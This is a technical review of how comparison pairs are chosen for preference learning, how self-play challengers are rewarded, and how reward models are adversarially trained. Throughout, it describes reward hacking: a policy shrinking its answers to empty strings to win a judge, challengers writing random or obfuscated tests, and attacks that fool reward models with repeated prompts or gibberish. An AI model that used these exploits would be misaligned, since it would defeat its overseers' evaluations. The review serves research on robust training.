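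Oh and colleagues tested four models with up to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. The judges included DeBERTa, a weak reward model; Skywork, a stronger one; Beaver, a safety model; and three versions of GPT-5. The main measure was how often the judge preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's. Each result is an average over three runs. Training on random pairs gave a higher average than training on selected pairs in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge. With the full GPT-5 as judge, the model trained on random pairs won 54.7% of the time and the model trained on selected pairs won 49.0%, which is no better than the starting model.

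The win rate is a doubtful measure, however, because the model can learn to exploit the judge. In one run where Beaver judged the small model Gemma-2B, the responses became shorter and shorter. By step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate had risen above 70%. For this reason, Oh and colleagues also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

Oh and colleagues found the clearest benefit of selection in benchmark accuracy. When they trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness with random pairs, its accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with Beaver as judge and 12.4 points with DeBERTa. With selected pairs, it hardly changed. They conclude that selection may prevent collapse in fragile settings, but their other results make this less convincing. In two tests with Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy also fell by an average of more than 10 points with random pairs but not with selected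 ones. In another test with that model, only selection led to a large fall (9.4 points), and in two tests with other models, both methods did. In most of these cases, the spread between runs was larger than the average fall, which suggests that one run in three collapsed. There are too few collapsed runs to tell whether selection prevents collapse.

Selection also took 20.2 times as long as random choice, with each round of choosing and training taking 181 seconds instead of 9. This is a serious drawback when a program supplies the labels. It would matter much less with human labellers, because the extra time is shorter than the five minutes that Gleave and Irving allow for a single comparison.

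DRTS and the selector of Oh and colleagues both select for large differences, but only DRTS clearly beat random choice. One likely reason is that DRTS chose from the outputs of thirty models of very different sizes, which give both excellent and terrible responses to the same prompt, while repeated samples from one model tend to be of similar quality. DRTS also used an ensemble trained on the judge's labels to find the differences. Oh and colleagues tested only one selector and two sources of prompts, and they leave open whether their result holds for much larger models.

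### Why an unpredictable answer can still inform

The results with DPO favour pairs that are easy to tell apart, but there is a standard argument for asking about close ones. Let $d$ be the true difference in reward between two responses. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a labeller prefers the first with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-d})$. Let $y$ be 1 if the labeller picks the first response and 0 otherwise. A small increase in $d$ changes the log-probability of the answer at the rate $y - p$. The Fisher information, which measures how precisely an answer can pin down $d$, is the average square of that rate:

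$$I(d) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-p)^2\big] = p(1-p).$$

It is highest at a tie, where it equals 0.25, and falls to 0.105 at a difference of 2 and 0.018 at a difference of 4. With 100 independent answers, the typical error in the estimate of $d$ is about 0.2 for a tie and 0.75 for a difference of 4.

The expected counts show why. If the responses are equally good, about 50 of 100 labellers will pick the first, and if $d$ is 1, about 73 will, which is an easy difference to notice. If $d$ is 4, about 98 will pick the first, and if $d$ is 5, about 99 will, so even 100 answers can hardly distinguish the two. When the responses are equally good, each answer is as unpredictable as a coin toss, but the answers together show that the responses are close.

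This is consistent with the zero information gain of Query A, the choice between two greetings. The learner already knew that the user would pick at random, so it had nothing left to learn about $d$. Fisher information does not account for what the learner already knows.

A reward model also has to learn more than one difference. It has to learn how much each feature of a response matters, so that it can score responses nobody has labelled. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights $\beta$, and $x_i$ lists the differences in those features between the two responses of pair $i$. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the Fisher information about the weights as

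$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, x_i x_i^{\top}.$$

Two identical responses have $x_i = 0$. They tie, so $p_i(1-p_i)$ is at its maximum, yet the answer carries no information about the weights.

With a single feature of weight 1, the information is $x^2 p(1-p)$. It is only 0.01 for a difference of 0.2, because the responses are too alike, and 0.09 for a difference of 6, because the answer is almost certain in advance. It is highest at a difference of about 2.4, where it reaches 0.44 and the labeller picks the better response 92% of the time. So even when the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the most informative comparison has a fairly predictable answer.

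When a reward model has several features, a predicted tie can be very informative. Suppose accuracy and brevity both have a weight of 1, and one response is better on accuracy by 2 and worse on brevity by 2. The labeller is equally likely to pick either response, and the choice gives nearly ten times as much information about the balance between the two weights as it would if the responses differed by 2 on accuracy alone. A selector that looks only for predictions near 50% gives this useful trade-off the same score as a pair of identical responses.

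### Near-ties, moderate gaps and large gaps

Shen and colleagues turn this formula into a selector called D-opt, which picks the set of comparisons with the largest determinant of $\mathcal{I}$. The determinant is a single number that is large only if the set is informative about every combination of features, which are taken from the reward model's last layer. D-opt therefore favours pairs of responses that differ in many ways, with a moderate difference in reward. Shen and colleagues compare asking about an obvious pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which gives little information about either player.

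Shen and colleagues compared eight selectors using responses from three language models to prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. In each round, the selector picked 125 to 1,000 comparisons from roughly 20,000. D-opt and a version that accounts for earlier labels led to more accurate rankings of new responses than the other selectors, which included BatchBALD and choosing the pairs closest to 50%. Their results also varied less between runs. Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts improved every selector, especially the one that picks pairs closest to 50%. Based on the formula, this may be because responses to different prompts can have similar rewards and still differ in many features, whereas two responses to the same prompt are often similar.

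Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, make the case for near-ties. Their goal is to put the two responses of every pair in the right order, and they criticise D-opt and related designs for trying to make all the estimates precise. If a learner is already confident that one response is better by somewhere between 1 and 5, a more precise estimate won't change the order. Their simpler algorithm asks about the pair with the most remaining uncertainty,

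$$D - |\hat d|,$$

where $\hat d$ is the estimated difference in reward and $D$ is the margin of error. For the pair just described, $\hat d$ is 3 and $D$ is 2, which gives −1. A pair with an estimate of 0.1 and a margin of 0.5 gets 0.4, so the algorithm asks about that one first, although its estimate is already more precise.

Zhao and Jun illustrate the saving with $k$ unrelated pairs. The difference in reward is 1 in every pair except one, where it is a small number $\varepsilon$. A selector designed for equal precision gives every pair as many labels as the hardest one, so the number of labels it needs grows like $k/\varepsilon^2$. For their algorithm, the number grows like $k + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants and logarithms, their algorithm needs 200 labels and the equal-precision selector needs 10,000.

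Most of those labels still go to one close pair. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, being reasonably sure which of two responses is better takes about 1,500 labels if their rewards differ by 0.1, and about 20 if they differ by 1. The extra labels are worth collecting if the order of every pair matters equally. They may not be for training a language model, because choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal responses does little harm. Zhao and Jun leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained with it.

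The studies therefore disagree less than their advice suggests, because they have different goals and make different assumptions.

| Pairs to ask about | Proposed by | Goal | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ties whose order is still unsettled | Zhao and Jun | The right order for every pair | Answers follow the assumed preference model, and no pair is exactly tied |
| Moderate differences in reward, varied features | Shen and colleagues | Accurate ranking of new responses | Answers follow the Bradley-Terry rule, and the last layer captures the relevant features |
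| Large differences in reward | Melikidze and colleagues | A better language model, and a good reward model | The pool contains large differences, and the ensemble can find them |

The judge in ActiveUltraFeedback ran without random sampling, so it would have given the same pair essentially the same scores each time, whereas the Bradley-Terry argument requires labels that vary randomly. Labeling a near-tie 100 times with such a judge would repeat the same answer and wouldn't reveal that the pair is close. That answer may also depend on some quirk of the judge. This may be why pairs with large gaps did no worse than random pairs for the reward model in the five-seed check, even though $p(1-p)$ is small for them. Shen and colleagues also took their labels from existing reward models, so their results don't show how well D-opt works when human labelers make mistakes.

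Human labels have the opposite problem. Melo and colleagues note that labellers typically agree on only 60% to 75% of comparisons. If every pair were equally hard and labellers followed the Bradley-Terry rule, that would imply a reward difference of about 1 to 1.8. Many ordinary comparisons are then already fairly close, so a selector that looks for even closer ones will often pick pairs that labellers can't tell apart.

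The assumption that no pair is exactly tied matters most for such pairs. If a labeller guesses, each response wins half the time, just as if they were equally good. The estimated difference stays near zero however many labels the learner collects, so some uncertainty always remains. Once the algorithm of Zhao and Jun has settled the order of the other pairs, it will use all its remaining queries on this one. A selector that looks for large differences would avoid such a pair only if it predicted a small difference. It would still ask Query C, the choice between two programs, because it predicts a large difference there.

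## Question generators rewarded for a divided solver

Comparisons at least get their labels from an outside judge, whereas R-Zero's solver trains on pseudo-labels, its own most common answers.

### How R-Zero trains its two models

*R-Zero* alternates between five training steps for the challenger and fifteen for the solver. The challenger earns a reward proportional to $\min(p, 1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of the solver's ten attempts that give the most common answer. It loses some of that reward for questions that resemble others in the batch. The challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and R-Zero keeps those for which $p$ is between 0.3 and 0.7. When the solver trains on these questions, it earns 1 for matching the pseudo-label, which is the most common answer, and 0 otherwise.

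Both models learn by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which takes each output's reward, subtracts the average for its group, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the challenger writes four questions and three score 0.3. The fourth is reinforced equally whether it scores 0.4 or 0.5, because the division removes the size of the gap. A small scoring advantage for ambiguous questions can therefore change the challenger a great deal over many steps.

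The theoretical case for the reward is a lower bound on how far the solver is from the best possible one:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(S \,\|\, S^*) \ge \frac{p(1-p)}{2\beta^2}.$$

The left side measures the distance between the current solver $S$ and the optimal solver $S^*$, and the constant $\beta$ sets the strength of regularization. The bound is highest at $p = 0.5$. But $S^*$ is optimal only for the reward, which the solver gets for matching the pseudo-label, whether or not that label is correct. The bound shows how much training can change the solver, but the change may not be an improvement. If a question has two natural readings and the attempts split six to four between them, training teaches the solver to prefer the reading that happened to get six.

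A solver can still learn from pseudo-labels. If its wrong answers are always the same, the majority of ten attempts is right about 73% of the time when the solver is right 60% of the time, and about 27% of the time when it is right 40% of the time, counting ties as half. In *RISE*, Xu, Miao and colleagues (2026) suggest that this kind of voting helps on average because models are more often right than wrong, which would explain why self-play works with imperfect labels.

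R-Zero also includes a comparison with an untrained challenger, which writes questions without a reward for dividing the solver. Across four base models, its questions produced between about a quarter and two thirds of the full method's improvement in mathematics, so the reward for uncertainty helped over three rounds. After a fourth round, the average score of the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 49.07 to 46.52.

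### Harder questions and worse questions

R-Zero's developers checked the pseudo-labels for 200 questions from each of the first three rounds against GPT-4o's answers, which they treated as correct. The table gives the percentage of pseudo-labels that matched.

| | Round 1 questions | Round 2 questions | Round 3 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels | 79.0 | 69.0 | 63.0 |
| Starting model | 48.0 | 52.5 | 44.0 |
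| Solver after round 1 | 59.0 | 53.0 | 47.0 |
| Solver after round 3 | 61.0 | 53.5 | 50.5 |

R-Zero attributes the fall in label accuracy to harder questions, citing the round 1 solver, whose score fell from 59% to 47%. Part of that drop comes from the filter, which keeps questions that divide the current solver. The current solver was the starting model in round 1 and a trained solver afterwards, so the filter lowers the starting model's score on the first set and the trained solvers' scores on the later ones. The starting model's score fell by only 4 points, within the sampling error of about 5, so the real drop is probably between 4 and 12 points.

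Even that change need not mean harder mathematics. GPT-4o answers even questions that have no answer, and a solver that disagrees with it counts as wrong. *Questioning the Questions* found that the share of valid questions fell from 76.5% to 39.5% over five rounds, which suggests that this matters a lot. Suppose pseudo-labels match the judge's answer on 85% of valid questions and 35% of invalid ones in every round. The fall in validity would then reduce measured accuracy from 73% to 55% without any valid question becoming harder.

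Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, also found that a fixed model got more of R-Zero's questions wrong as training continued. They attribute this mainly to the questions becoming extremely long. The variety of word pairs fell from 35 to below 20 on their scale in the first 50 steps. It rose again later, but longer questions contain more distinct word pairs even if their content is no more varied.

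The questions probably became both harder and worse, and label accuracy alone can't separate the two. Measured accuracy also depends on the judge. With Gemini as the judge, the accuracy of the pseudo-labels for the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 71.0% in the first round to 42.2% in the fourth. Chengsong Huang, one of R-Zero's lead developers, acknowledged in VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling* that the decline is a fundamental problem for this kind of training.

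R-Zero nevertheless doubts that bad labels are the main cause of the later fall in performance. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to decline when its labels were still 70.6% accurate, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until label accuracy fell to 48.8%. The paper suggests instead that models lose diversity and amplify their own biases when they train only on their own output. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't rule out bad labels, since a larger model may tolerate more of them.

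The filter has a similarly mixed record. R-Zero describes it as quality control, because very inconsistent answers often mean that a question is ambiguous. Removing the filter lowered the average mathematics score from 49.07 to 47.35 and the general reasoning score from 31.15 to 26.69. Yet in the fifth round of the audit, the questions that passed the filter were invalid more often than the full set the challenger wrote. A plausible reason is that the filter removes clear questions, on which the solver's answers agree, as well as gibberish, on which they vary widely.

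### Random tests and a single difficulty dial

Replacing the majority vote with a program that checks answers solves only part of the problem. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, one language model inserts bugs into real software and also learns to repair them. As the challenger, it submits a bug together with tests, and automatic checks confirm that the tests pass on the original code and that the bug makes some of them fail. Eight repair attempts follow. If $s$ is the share of attempts that pass all the tests, the challenger's reward is

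$$r(s) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the bug fails the checks,} \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1, \\ 1 - 1.8s & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This seems to favour bugs that are almost impossible to repair, but with only eight attempts, such a bug will often get no successful repair at all. What matters to the challenger is the expected reward for a bug whose true solve rate is $p$. With $G$ attempts, it is

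$$R(p) = \sum_{k=0}^{G} \binom{G}{k} p^k (1-p)^{G-k}\, r(k/G).$$

With eight attempts, the expected reward simplifies to $1 - 1.8p - 1.8(1-p)^8$. It peaks at 0.37 when the solve rate is about 26%, and falls to 0.09 at 50% and −0.28 at 5%.

An appendix to the paper explains that a very capable challenger could reach this rate with a test that ignores the solver's work and passes at random 26% of the time. Requiring tests to give the same result each time would not prevent this, because a test could compute a seemingly random number from the text of the repaired code. It would then give identical repairs the same result but pass or fail different repairs by luck. The test could also detect the original code and always pass it, which would satisfy the automatic checks.

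If the challenger can't choose the tests, it can put the random failure in the program and obfuscate the rest of the code so thoroughly that the solver can't find the failure. The solver could lower its own success rate by making the program worse, but it has no reason to. This argument is theoretical, and the paper notes that even a superintelligent challenger might not find such a strategy if it didn't know what kind of game it was playing.

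In the second, simpler strategy, the challenger relies on a single way to adjust difficulty. The paper's example is long multiplication, where the challenger can keep adding digits as the solver improves. Another example is to chain several problems together and require the solver to get all of them right. If the solver gets each problem right 70% of the time, a chain of four has a solve rate of 24%. When the solver improves to 80%, a chain of six has a solve rate of 26%, and at 90%, a chain of thirteen has a solve rate of 25%. The questions are valid and the answers correct, but the solver learns only a narrow skill and eventually stops improving.

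The paper recommends basing the questions on large and varied real data, such as code repositories, and keeping the challenger close to its original instructions. It also advises against using self-play to improve natural language skills without continued exposure to human language, because two models that talk only to each other may drift into their own language. In effect, these recommendations limit self-play to keep the challenger from becoming good enough to find its best strategy.

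An ablation makes that advice easier to accept. The researchers replaced the solve-rate reward with one that gave the challenger 1 if its bug passed the automatic checks and −1 otherwise. The original reward had only a "slight and largely negligible advantage". They think the advantage was small because the solve rate is noisy and because a single number gives the challenger little information about how to write a better bug. If the true solve rate is 26%, a rate measured from eight attempts has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

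The instructions to the challenger had a clearer effect. When the researchers simply asked for bugs, the challenger mostly made trivial one-line changes, and the solver learned least. The solver learned more when they asked the challenger to remove large pieces of code, and most when they sometimes asked the challenger to undo past changes instead. In this setting, a developer could drop the solve rate from the reward without losing much, and doing so would remove the incentive to write random tests. The challenger would still change during training, because it shares its parameters with the solver.

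### Disagreement among several solvers

Selvendran and Zhang hoped to improve on R-Zero's reward by adding their disagreement score. If the three solvers submit the answers $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the score is the entropy $H$ of those answers divided by its largest possible value:

$$r_{\text{dis}} = \frac{H(a_1, a_2, a_3)}{\log 3}.$$

The full reward is $r_{\text{unc}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{dis}} - r_{\text{rep}}$, where $r_{\text{unc}}$ is $\min(p, 1-p)$ over all thirty attempts and $r_{\text{rep}}$ is the penalty for repetition. The paper argues for the disagreement term, $r_{\text{dis}}$, on the grounds that models may disagree on a question even when each is confident, which one solver's uncertainty would miss.

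An ambiguous question can earn the maximum disagreement score. Suppose the challenger asks, "A shop raises the price of a $50 lamp by 10%, and then by 10 more. What does the lamp cost now?" The second increase could be 10% of the new price, 10% of the original price or 10 dollars, which gives $60.50, $60 or $65. If each solver confidently adopts a different reading, the three answers all differ and the score is 1. If each solver picks a reading at random, the average score is still 0.61. Training on this question would not help a solver with mathematics.

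The gain of 1.34 points on competition mathematics came from one round with the new reward, so, as Selvendran and Zhang acknowledge, it doesn't show whether the method avoids R-Zero's later decline. The comparison also seems to favour their method, because the baseline was the solver from R-Zero's first round, while theirs had an additional round of challenger and solver training. In R-Zero's experiments, a second round added 0.38 points for a model of the same size, so the extra training may explain part of the gain. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, their solver scored 0.60 points lower than the baseline.

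During training, the uncertainty term stayed near 0.20 while the disagreement term rose. The challenger was therefore learning to write questions that split the three solvers without making their pooled answers much less consistent.

### Checking questions for validity and relevance

RISE adds two direct checks. Its challenger writes questions about unlabelled images, and a copy of the current solver judges whether each question is clear and answerable from the image, then whether the majority answer is correct. The solver trains only on questions that pass both checks.

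Without the checks, fewer than 10% of later-stage questions were valid and correctly labeled. Many asked for an estimate of a quantity that could not be determined from the image. Xu and colleagues describe such questions as a convenient way to make the solver's answers disagree, because its guesses naturally vary.

They measured the effect of the checks on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which averaged 48.17 on seven benchmarks before training. The table shows its scores during training. The two models take turns every 5 steps with fast alternation and every 20 steps with slow alternation.

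| Training method | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast alternation, no checks | 50.43 | 50.42 | 44.85 |
| Fast alternation, with checks | 50.64 | 51.65 | 51.71 |
| Slow alternation, no checks | 49.58 | 50.32 | 49.96 |
| Slow alternation, with checks | 49.81 | 50.80 | 50.80 |

At step 60, the checks added 6.86 points with fast alternation but only 0.84 with slow alternation. Faster feedback helps the solver at first, but it probably also lets the challenger learn sooner which bad questions earn reward. The collapse without checks is better evidence against R-Zero's doubts about bad labels than the comparison of model sizes, because the runs used the same model and number of training steps. The ablation removed both checks together, so it does not show which mattered more.

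The checks are imperfect. With the larger model Qwen3.5-Plus as the standard, the solver caught about 90% of the bad examples, and about 70% of those it rejected were bad. If half of all candidates were bad, a filter with these error rates would leave a training set in which 14% were bad and would discard 39% of the good examples. That is a reasonable tradeoff when new questions are easy to generate. The solver's judgement did not get clearly worse during training, which was a risk because the same model judges and solves the questions.

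The challenger can still profit from invalid questions, however. Its reward is

$$\min(c, 1-c) + 0.2v + 0.2b,$$

where $c$ is the share of attempts that gave the most common answer, $v$ is 1 for a valid question and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is a bonus for neglected skills. An invalid question that splits the solver evenly earns 0.5 from the first term. A valid question on which eight of ten attempts agree earns 0.4 from the first two. The filter keeps the invalid question away from the solver, but the challenger still learns to write more like it.

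Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, multiply the two parts of the reward instead, so a question with no value earns nothing however well it divides the solver. Their solver writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can verify each proof. For each theorem the solver has not yet proved, the challenger writes a simpler related one, and the solver tries it eight times. The challenger's reward is

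$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}.$$

$R_{\text{solve}}$ is zero if no attempt succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% of its batch. Otherwise, it is one minus the solve rate. $R_{\text{guide}}$ comes from a third copy of the starting model, called the Guide, which rates how relevant and clearly stated the new theorem is.

Without the Guide, the challenger's theorems degenerated even though Lean checked every proof. More than 80% had conclusions that joined alternatives with "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the original length. The solver got more problems it could train on but proved fewer of the 3,323 target theorems. In a curve fitted to the results, the share of targets proved eventually reaches 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. Bailey and colleagues treat differences below 1.1 points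 with caution, so this 1.6-point difference is probably real but small.

Showing the challenger an unsolved theorem seems to matter more. Without either the Guide or the target theorems, the challenger still produced many problems of suitable difficulty, but the solver did no better than one trained only on the targets. With target theorems but no Guide, the solver clearly did better. An unchanging challenger was also worse than a trained one, because the solver soon mastered the kind of problem it wrote. In the bug experiment, by contrast, feedback from the solver hardly mattered, perhaps because the challenger there kept changing along with the solver.

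The Guide also depended on human judgement. The researchers ran a long trial, read the challenger's problems and told the Guide to penalise the flaws they found. This method is sensible, but the resulting rubric covers only flaws that appeared in the trial. The researchers expect that harder problems will require a Guide that learns during training.

### Documents and human examples

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* recommends real data as a source of questions, and several systems also use it as a source of answers. In SPICE, a 2025 method, the challenger reads a document and writes a question with an answer taken from it. The solver must answer without seeing the document. *WIST* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to pages from the open web. Its system finds these pages by splitting a subject into ever narrower topics, and it returns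 more often to topics whose questions have recently divided the solver.

The challenger's reward in WIST is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(p(1-p) - 0.25)^2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $p$ is now the share of attempts that match the document's answer and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the reward falls away from $p = 0.5$. If a question makes no sense, few attempts will match and the reward will usually be low. But a question with two readings can still earn the maximum if half the attempts adopt the document's reading. So can a yes-or-no question about a detail that only the document contains, since a solver that guesses will be right half the time.

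WIST's developers trained four models with each method and averaged the scores on eleven benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning.

| Base model | Before training | R-Zero | SPICE | WIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.3 | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.1 | 45.5 | 46.0 | 46.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 13.2 | 22.5 | 25.2 | 24.5 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 22.9 | 30.6 | 31.4 | 32.6 |

Both grounded methods beat R-Zero on every model, by 0.5 to 2.7 points, but R-Zero already accounts for most of the improvement. Documents also give the solver new knowledge, which would raise its scores even if the challenger wrote as many confusing questions as before.

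In R-Few, Yu and colleagues instead show the challenger up to five example questions each time it writes a new one. The examples come from 1% or 5% of a human-curated collection of 232,000 questions. With Qwen3-8B, R-Zero averaged 53.7 on nine benchmarks, while R-Few averaged 55.1 with the smaller sample and 56.7 with the larger. A model trained on the whole collection averaged 56.0. R-Few's questions also stayed about the same length throughout training but became harder for a fixed model, which is a good sign that the examples steered the challenger away from just writing longer questions.

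The effect on the solver is less clear, because the solver also trains on the human questions, with extra weight. The ablations remove the challenger's training, its initial practice with the question format, or the selection of questions by difficulty, but never the human examples alone. Some of the solver's gain may therefore come from training directly on a few thousand good labels, and that part would remain if the challenger never saw them.

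### Regret and learnability

Research on environment design faced the same problem before language models wrote their own questions. There, a generator builds mazes or other simulated worlds in which an agent trains. A generator that earns reward whenever the agent fails will build mazes with no way out. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues proposed an alternative called PAIRED in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). A second agent attempts the same maze, and the generator's reward is the difference in their results:

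$$\text{regret} \approx U(\text{second agent}) - U(\text{first agent}),$$

where $U$ is the average return. True regret compares the first agent with the best possible one, and the second agent is a practical substitute. An impossible maze earns the generator nothing, because both agents fail. Neither does a maze whose exit opens at random, because both agents succeed equally often.

That last result holds only when the generator compares the two agents' average scores. If it compares the second agent's best attempt with the first agent's average, a random exit looks valuable again. With eight attempts and an exit that opens half the time, the second agent almost always succeeds at least once, so the estimated regret is close to 0.5 even though neither agent has anything to learn.

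A simpler score, often called learnability, is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's verified success rate. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found that common estimates of regret mostly tracked the success rate, and that choosing environments with high learnability worked better. One argument for this score is that a small increase in the log-odds of the agent choosing a successful action raises its success rate in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is zero when the agent always fails or always succeeds.

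The argument assumes that success depends on what the agent does. Let $q(a)$ be the chance that attempt $a$ passes the test. The score then splits into two parts:

$$p(1-p) = \operatorname{Var}_a[q(a)] + \mathbb{E}_a[q(a)(1-q(a))].$$

The first part comes from differences between attempts, which the agent can learn from. The second comes from the test's own randomness. If every attempt has a 50% chance of passing, the first part is zero and the second is 0.25, so the score is at its maximum for the same reason that prediction error is high in front of a noisy television. An ordinary proof checker makes the second part zero because it always gives the same result for the same proof. The pseudo-random test in the software example also makes it zero, but its results still can't be learned. Deterministic checks therefore need to follow a rule that the solver could in principle discover.

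The table compares the three scores on five questions. On each question, the solver's attempts split evenly between two answers. The regret column assumes a second solver that is right 90% of the time on the first question and does no better than the first solver on the others.

| Question | R-Zero's score | Verified $p(1-p)$ | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, and the second solver can do it | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
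| Hard, and neither solver can do it reliably | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Contradictory, so no answer passes | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Two readings, and the checker accepts one | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Answer set by a hidden coin toss | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Rewarding regret excludes all three bad questions, but it also excludes the second question, from which a solver could learn. It works best when the second solver is somewhat more capable than the first. If the second solver knows facts the first has no way to learn, regret stays high while the first solver makes no progress.

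Verification removes contradictory questions, but it leaves ambiguous ones and doesn't ensure that a question is worth answering. *Absolute Zero* (2025) checks both questions and answers by running code, so it needs no pseudo-labels. In R-Zero's own comparison, R-Zero still had higher average mathematics scores on all four base models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Absolute Zero's model trained on programming tasks and R-Zero's on mathematics, so correct answers to less relevant questions may have helped less than partly wrong answers to relevant ones.

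## Disagreement between reward models as a search target

In self-play, a question that the evaluator gets wrong is at best a waste. But a developer testing a reward model wants to find bad responses that the reward model scores highly, before a language model learns to exploit these errors (known as reward hacking).

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) looks for such responses where two reward models disagree. Other researchers had used this kind of disagreement to choose comparisons for labelling. The paper's method, Adv-RM, uses it as the reward for a language model that writes attacks.

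### From maximum spread to a lopsided objective

Adv-RM trains the attacker by reinforcement learning. Let $R_1$ be the score from the reward model under attack and $R_2$ the score from another reward model, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The original objective was to find a response $y$ to prompt $x$ that maximises the spread of the scores,

$$\max\ \text{std}\big(R_1(x,y), R_2(x,y)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_1(x,y) > T(x),$$

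where the floor $T(x)$ is the average $R_1$ score of the starting model's responses to that prompt. With two reward models, the spread is proportional to $|R_1 - R_2|$.

Bukharin and colleagues saw a problem with this. Both models may like a response and differ only in how much. Scores of 5 and 2 are as far apart as scores of 1 and −2, but only the negative score suggests that $R_1$ has made a mistake. They therefore changed the objective to

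$$\max\ R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_1(x,y) > T(x),$$

and tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 10$, scores of 1 and −2 earn the attacker 21, while scores of 5 and 2 earn −15. A response below the floor gets $R_1$ minus a large constant.

At these values of $\lambda$, lowering $R_2$ by 1 has the same effect on the objective as raising $R_1$ by 10, so the objective has little to do with disagreement itself. The attacker looks for responses that $R_2$ scores very low and $R_1$ still scores above average.

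A filter then keeps the responses the attacker wrote during training that are above the floor and have an $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ at least 1.96 standard deviations above the starting model's average. If the values were normally distributed, about one in forty of the starting model's responses would reach that level.

Bukharin and colleagues assume, without checking, that the remaining responses are bad. They pair each one with an ordinary response that $R_1$ scores above average and label the ordinary response as preferred. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the training data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack the new model. After two rounds, the attack no longer works.

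### How well the attack and the retraining work

In a synthetic test, a large reward model supplied the gold scores, and two smaller ones learned from its preferences with different random seeds. Under the strict standard, an attack succeeded if $R_1$ scored the response above average but the response's gold score was more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on 92.9% of training prompts and all test prompts.

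The same paper reports attacks on three leading reward models. The table gives the percentage of attacks in which the reward model preferred the adversarial response but the judge preferred the ordinary one.

| Reward model under attack | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79 | 76 | 82 |

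The human figures come from four annotators and 50 responses per method, so the lower two are uncertain by about 5 points. One reward model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model worked weakly or not at all on the others.

Llama 405B is the outlier, confirming only 24% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron. An attack counted as confirmed only if the judge preferred the ordinary response in both orders of presentation, so inconsistency may explain part of the gap. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that these responses can also fool model judges. That seems plausible here, because the judge and the reward model both come from the Llama family, and the judge confirmed most attacks on the other two reward models.

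The unchecked labels assume that the ordinary response is better. For the two Nemotron models, people did not prefer the ordinary response in about one pair in five, so a reward model trained on such pairs would learn from some wrong or arbitrary labels. Bukharin and colleagues retrained smaller reward models, however, and the assumption held nearly every time in the synthetic test.

With real preference data, language models trained against the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. The best quality reached in the synthetic test rose only slightly, and accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, went from 83.3% to 84.0%. The method therefore mostly improved robustness, and it tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made results worse, perhaps because the attacks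 are so alike. A simpler method, which adds comparisons with random responses to other prompts, also compared well, though training was less stable.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) supports the view that robustness differs from ordinary accuracy. Its reward model with the most adversarial training fit held-out data worse than the one with none, yet it produced better language models.

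A developer doesn't have to assume the label if something else can check the response. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), the attacker writes single steps of a solution, and a program compares the numbers, names and operations in each step with a reference solution. The attacker's reward is 1 for a wrong step that the reward model accepts, 0 for a wrong step that it rejects, and −1 for a correct step. This check is safer than relying on a second model's low score, but it needs a reference solution, which most requests to a chatbot don't have.

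### Disagreement as a penalty, a filter or a target

In the synthetic test, Bukharin and colleagues also measured the correlation between the reward models' uncertainty and response quality, as measured by the gold score. It was −0.05 for ordinary responses from the starting model and −0.70 for adversarial responses from the attacker. Squaring these correlations shows that uncertainty accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in quality in the ordinary responses and 49% in the adversarial ones.

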